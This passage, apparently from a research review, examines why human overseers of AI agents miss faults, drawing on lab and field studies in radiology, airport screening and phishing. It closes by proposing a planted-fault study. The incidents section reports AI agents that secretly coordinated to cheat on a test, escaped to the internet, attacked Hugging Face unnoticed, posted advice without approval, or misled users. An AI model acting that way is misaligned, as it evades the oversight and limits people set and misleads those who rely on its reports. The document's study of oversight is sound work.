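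The overseers in these cases were experts who were looking hard for faults, so complacency can't explain why the faults were difficult to see. The usual cues, a plausible number and graph, did not reveal them. The log may contain better cues, but finding them takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The record was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. The fieldwork shows how faults can go unnoticed, but it covers a few selected cases from one laboratory, so it can't show how often this happens.

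### Warning signs in logs

Passi also co-wrote both the interview study with Dhanorkar and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the three works are not independent. In the last of them, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through approval fatigue. Users also get less practice at the work itself, which leaves them less able to judge it when a serious fault appears. If developers then train agents on these users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed accounts that tired people accept. The paper presents this loop as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

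Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but one session is too short to show whether people adapt over months.

The paper proposes several signs that a reviewer's attention is failing:

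- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.
- The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.
- The reviewer misses known errors that someone has planted in the agent's work.

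Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Reviewers take less time once they learn where to look, and they disagree with an agent less when it improves. Planted errors are more informative because the manager knows the right answer, but a single miss is weak evidence of decline. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors when alert and 50% when tired. A manager would need about 17 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

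Researchers have hardly used logs to test these signs. Anthropic's experiment comes closest. Its testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, and because the commands were planted, the experiment could confirm that detection had really declined. But the company published no review times, and nobody seems to have shown that falling review times predict missed faults among people who oversee agents. To test this, researchers would need to record how long each person spent on each approval, plant faults at random moments, and check whether people who had sped up missed more of them.

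Even a sign that passed this test could stop working once managers relied on it. A reviewer who knows that the company times each approval can leave the window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the fact that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance.

### Incidents involving a human lapse

After an incident, investigators can seldom separate an overseer's error from the agent's, because they need to know what the person saw and was asked. One case involving Waymo, a driverless-car company, is unusually clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety agency, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus was picking up children,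 with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

The car had stopped correctly but started moving again after the human assistant gave it a wrong answer. In signal detection terms, the assistant missed a signal at an approval checkpoint. The reason for the error is unknown. The assistant may have had a poor view or too little time, or may have answered out of habit after many false alarms. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made it seem that traffic could move. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses, so the assistant's answer can't explain the whole pattern.

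In a case at Meta, both the agent and people made mistakes. Futurism reports that an AI agent posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they were not authorised to see. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent itself made no technical changes. The account doesn't establish whether the second employee could reasonably have recognised the advice as bad.

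The lapse at OpenAI was organisational. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that staff did not notice for weeks. Staff eventually discovered that the agents had reached the internet, and they cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the agents broke out again, and no one noticed.

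In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but that OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until July 20. The company admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring systems had also failed to alert the researchers running the test. This shows that the company's oversight failed, but not that any individual saw a warning and misjudged it.

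Some agents also make their own faults harder to see. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. Missing a fault in such a case is weak evidence that the user was careless. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

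## Evidence from other monitoring jobs on whether laboratory results hold

Logs of agent use rarely show which approved actions were faulty. Hospitals and airports can avoid this problem by adding cases with a known answer to their staff's ordinary work. Psychologists have studied similar tasks in laboratories, so researchers can compare laboratory results with those from real work.

### Breast screening

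Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether professionals miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the routine workload of 14 radiologists under fictitious names. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours.

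The first two rows of the table give the results, and the last two follow from them.

| Measure | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

This is a strong test because the radiologists were doing their real job and did not know which cases were part of the study. Both settings used the same mammograms, so the clinic's higher miss rate can't be due to harder cases. The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were also visible, since at least one of the six readers found each of them in the test session, and seven were found by all six.

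The main weakness is that the setting changed along with the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% cancers would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder with apparently real patients. But interruptions or time pressure in the clinic might still have contributed. The lower sensitivity in the clinic is weak evidence of this, because rarity has little effect on sensitivity in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, each read once, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

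The radiologists' criterion shifted in the same direction as in laboratory studies, but only by about 0.4, compared with an average of 1.8 in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. Their criterion was also surprisingly low for such a rare disease. A value of 0.2 at a base rate of 0.3% is optimal if a missed cancer is about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. Miyazaki's students behaved as if the two errors were about equally bad. High stakes therefore seem to make professionals much more willing to flag a case, although they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

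### Projected threats at airports

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that airport screeners who had just completed their training also missed rare targets.

Many airports try to counter this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the method makes threats less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

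These scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean 82% on the rest. Planted faults in an agent's log could also overstate an overseer's accuracy if they look unlike the agent's real mistakes.

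Projected threats are still useful for comparing people, because screeners who catch more of them also do better on a certification test. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of this research, adds that screeners also look for other prohibited items, such as liquids, so they have something to report more often than many experiments assume. An overseer who flags small faults as well as dangerous ones might also benefit from having something to report more often, though nobody seems to have tested this.

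A particular kind of threat can be very rare even when threats overall are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that people are especially likely to miss exceedingly rare items. Their example is architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. Practice may not solve this problem. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which practice made people much better at recognising threats in X-ray images, but part of the gain applied only to the images they had practised on.

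### Long watches outside the laboratory

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. A security expert at an airport told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) that this limit probably came from vigilance research, in which detection often falls after about 15 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser and her co-authors question whether that research applies to screeners. In classic vigilance tasks, which are monotonous, people look for one simple signal against background noise, whereas screeners search complex images for many kinds of object and largely set their own pace. On this view, the monotony of the laboratory tasks causes some of the decline in detection.

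An earlier simulation supports this criticism. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no fall in professional screeners' performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks.

The 2023 study then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners could inspect bags for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The two groups caught almost the same share of projected threats (85.5% and 85.7%). Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell reliably over time only when the workload was high. In the fitted model, the high-workload rate drops from about 87% relatively early in a session to about 81% relatively late.

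The screeners could stop when they felt tired, which may have removed some of their worst minutes from the data. But they ended only 129 of 1,170 sessions for reasons of their own, so this is unlikely to have hidden a large decline. The average session lasted 35 minutes, so there is less evidence about the end of the hour. Projected threats appeared in about 2% of images and may have helped screeners stay alert, but an auditor who almost never finds a fault would not have that help.

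The decline in vigilance isn't purely a laboratory artefact, because it also appeared under high workload in an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30 minutes.

To explain this pattern, Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's theory that people save effort by working faster and becoming less willing to report a threat. A simple loss of attention doesn't fit well, because the screeners became faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Boredom is also a poor explanation, because it should do most damage when there is little to inspect. Buser and colleagues could not test whether the screeners' sensitivity also fell, because they did not know how many of the rejected bags were harmless.

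If this result carries over to AI agents, an auditor who reads a log at their own pace should be able to work for longer than the classic experiments suggest. A developer who faces rapid approval prompts is more like a screener at a busy checkpoint, and the decline among Anthropic's testers fits this comparison. Limiting how long people monitor may matter less than choosing the right people. In Buser's model, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload, date and time of day combined.

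### Operators of complex plants

Some of the strongest evidence that laboratory results don't carry over to other settings comes from simulated nuclear power plants. Laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that people cope worse when the automation fails because they have lost track of what is happening. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the pattern, although few of the studies involved professional operators in complex settings.

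Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator for *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. More automation did not produce the expected changes in workload or in how well crews handled failures. Crews' awareness of the situation improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Several researchers behind the meta-analysis objected that this was not a proper test. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), they raised five points:

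- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, not what those readings were at the time.
- Operators' own ratings of how far automation had put them out of touch did follow the predicted pattern.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
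- Jamieson and Skraaning had no measure of routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance during failures.

The first objection matters most for AI agents. Suppose an agent is helping an engineer deal with a server breakdown. A reliable agent may well make the breakdown easier to handle, which is the kind of benefit the nuclear experiment addresses. But oversight depends on whether the engineer would notice if the agent restarted the wrong server, which that benefit doesn't show. The fourth objection is also serious. A comparison in which eight crews each work under both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 times the usual variation between crews.

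In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Their results show that an effect found in simple tasks can be absent in a realistic simulation, but not that professionals are immune to it. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, reports that some laboratory results on automation held for expert operators in another complex simulation.

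Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making automation's workings visible seemed to help when the automation controlled individual components. The benefits did not reappear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency will help with agent-like systems. The third experiment's result agrees with the small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a clearer record did not help people find more of an agent's wrong answers.

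### Phishing training in the workplace

Laboratory studies of phishing training have often found that it helps people recognise fraudulent emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found a much smaller benefit at a large American healthcare organisation. They analysed a randomised trial in which 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four training pages or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

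On average, employees in the training groups clicked on the fake emails about 12% of the time, compared with 14% for the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since under 2% of employees clicked on a fake password notice while 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security training did no better than those who had done it long before.

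Training has also had disappointing results in other workplace trials. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and others, in which people who received training did worse than those who didn't. In a later, smaller study by the same team, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests.

One reason for the difference is that employees received very little training. They saw the training page only if they clicked, which the average employee did about once in eight months, and more than half of these visits ended within 10 seconds. In Singh's laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants got feedback on 40 emails in a row. The workplace trial shows that this kind of training has little value, but it doesn't show that intensive practice would fail. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less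 likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Forgetting may be another reason. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the benefits of security training disappeared after one month and others in which they disappeared after four or five months. The trial recorded only clicks, so it can't show whether trained employees became better at recognising phishing or just more suspicious of all email.

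A company that shows overseers a lesson each time they approve a planted fault could run into the same problems. Overseers who happened to catch the fault would not see the lesson, and busy ones might close it unread. The company would also need an untrained control group. Otherwise, if the planted faults were easier to spot one month, the training would seem to have worked.

### How agent oversight differs from laboratory tasks

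The table compares typical laboratory tasks with the oversight of AI agents. The last two columns are inferences, based mainly on instance-based learning (IBL), and researchers have not tested them on people who oversee agents.

| Feature | Laboratory tasks | Agent oversight | Recency effect (inference) | Frequency effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Known to the researcher, often 1% to 50% | Usually unknown and possibly far lower | Long periods of too little concern, with brief alarm after a fault | Stronger, because sound actions dominate memory |
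| Feedback | Immediate and clear, or absent | Often late, partial or disputed | Depends on when the overseer hears of a fault, not when it happened | Favours trust if overseers count silence as success |
| Expertise | Mostly students and online workers | Anyone from beginners to specialists | Weaker in people with long experience of the agent | Stronger, because a long record slows the response to an update |
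| Stakes | Points or small payments | Sometimes lost data, money or safety | Stronger and longer-lasting after an alarming failure | Partly offset if overseers become readier to flag actions |
| Length of watch | Minutes or a few hours | Days or months, with breaks | Weaker straight after a break | Stronger as cases build up |
| Number of agents | Usually one aid | Often several | A failure by one agent lowers trust in similar ones | One agent's good record raises trust in the others |
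| Form of failure | A few kinds that repeat | New kinds after updates or on new tasks | Attention goes to the latest kind of fault | Past cases give little warning of a new kind |

The entry on stakes has some support from work outside the laboratory, because the radiologists' criterion was so low. The entry on new forms of failure fits Becker's finding that planted targets helped people find only similar targets. The other entries depend more on theory.

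The reasoning about expertise is that each new case shares weight in memory with all the old ones. With the usual decay parameter of 0.5, the latest of 20 cases carries 13% of the weight, but the latest of 1,000 carries only 1.6%. The delta rule gives the latest outcome the same weight however much experience the person has.

The entry on breaks applies only if memories fade with time as well as with new cases. For the overseer who saw 4 late failures in 20 actions, a break lasting as long as 100 actions would lower the remembered failure rate from 37% to 21%, because all 20 cases would count almost equally. An overseer could therefore return from holiday less concerned about an agent that has not improved.

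With several agents, the effect depends on how similar they seem. Suppose two agents do the same kind of work and the overseer tells them apart only by name. With the similarity settings described earlier, a failure by one agent would count 37% as much towards the overseer's judgement of the other as towards the judgement of the one that failed. This is reasonable if both agents run on the same underlying model, but misleading if they don't.

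### A direct test of transfer

Researchers could test these ideas by planting harmless faults in the work of a live agent. Suppose developers each review about 40 proposed actions a day from a coding agent. For ten working days, the researchers control when the planted faults appear. Another group from the same company judges the same actions in a laboratory session of two or three hours. The main strength of the breast screening study was that it also used the same cases in both settings.

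The planted faults should be copies of mistakes the agent has actually made, so that they don't stand out. If a developer approves one, the software blocks it and substitutes a correct action. The researchers should also insert actions known to be sound to measure false alarms, as Evans and colleagues did.

Developers would be randomly assigned to see either 4 or 20 planted faults among 400 actions, with all the faults scattered through either the first 100 actions or the last 100. An error report would follow each fault so that developers who missed it would still learn of it. The reports should not reveal that the faults were planted, because developers might then stop holding them against the agent. Developers would need to agree beforehand to a study with unannounced tests, and the researchers should explain everything at the end.

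Before starting, the researchers would register each theory's predictions. The table gives the failure rate that each theory predicts developers will remember after 400 actions, ignoring the agent's own faults. The IBL figures assume a decay of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and separate storage of every action, and the delta-rule figures assume a learning rate of 0.02.

| Planted faults | Equal weight for every action | IBL | Delta rule |
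|---|---|---|---|
| 4, early | 1% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 4, late | 1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 20, early | 5% | 2.8% | about 0% |
| 20, late | 5% | 9.6% | 17% |

Comparing early with late faults measures the effect of recency, and comparing 4 with 20 faults measures the effect of frequency. If there were a primacy effect, people would be more concerned after early faults than after late ones. Selective experience may explain the primacy effect in Lebiere's simulations, but it could not produce one here because everyone would see the same outcomes.

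The next day, the researchers would ask developers how many of the agent's next 100 actions they expected to be faulty. To measure reliance on the agent as well as stated beliefs, the researchers would also record how often developers opened an action's details before approving it.

The researchers could also test detection by planting four more faults in the following 400 actions for everyone. About 50 developers per group, or 200 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 60% and 75%, if judgements by the same person are only weakly correlated (0.1). The effect of frequency may be smaller than this. In a simulated camera watch described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, people missed about 45% of threats when 2 appeared in two hours and 25% when 25 appeared, a difference of 20 points for a twelvefold change in frequency. The proposed study changes frequency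 only fivefold.

The study could cause harm if a long run without planted faults made developers careless about the agent's real ones. Aviation authorities allowed Buser's airport study only if the researchers monitored detection and stopped the study at once if security was at risk. A study of agents would need a similar rule, with independent reviewers checking a sample of approved actions each day.
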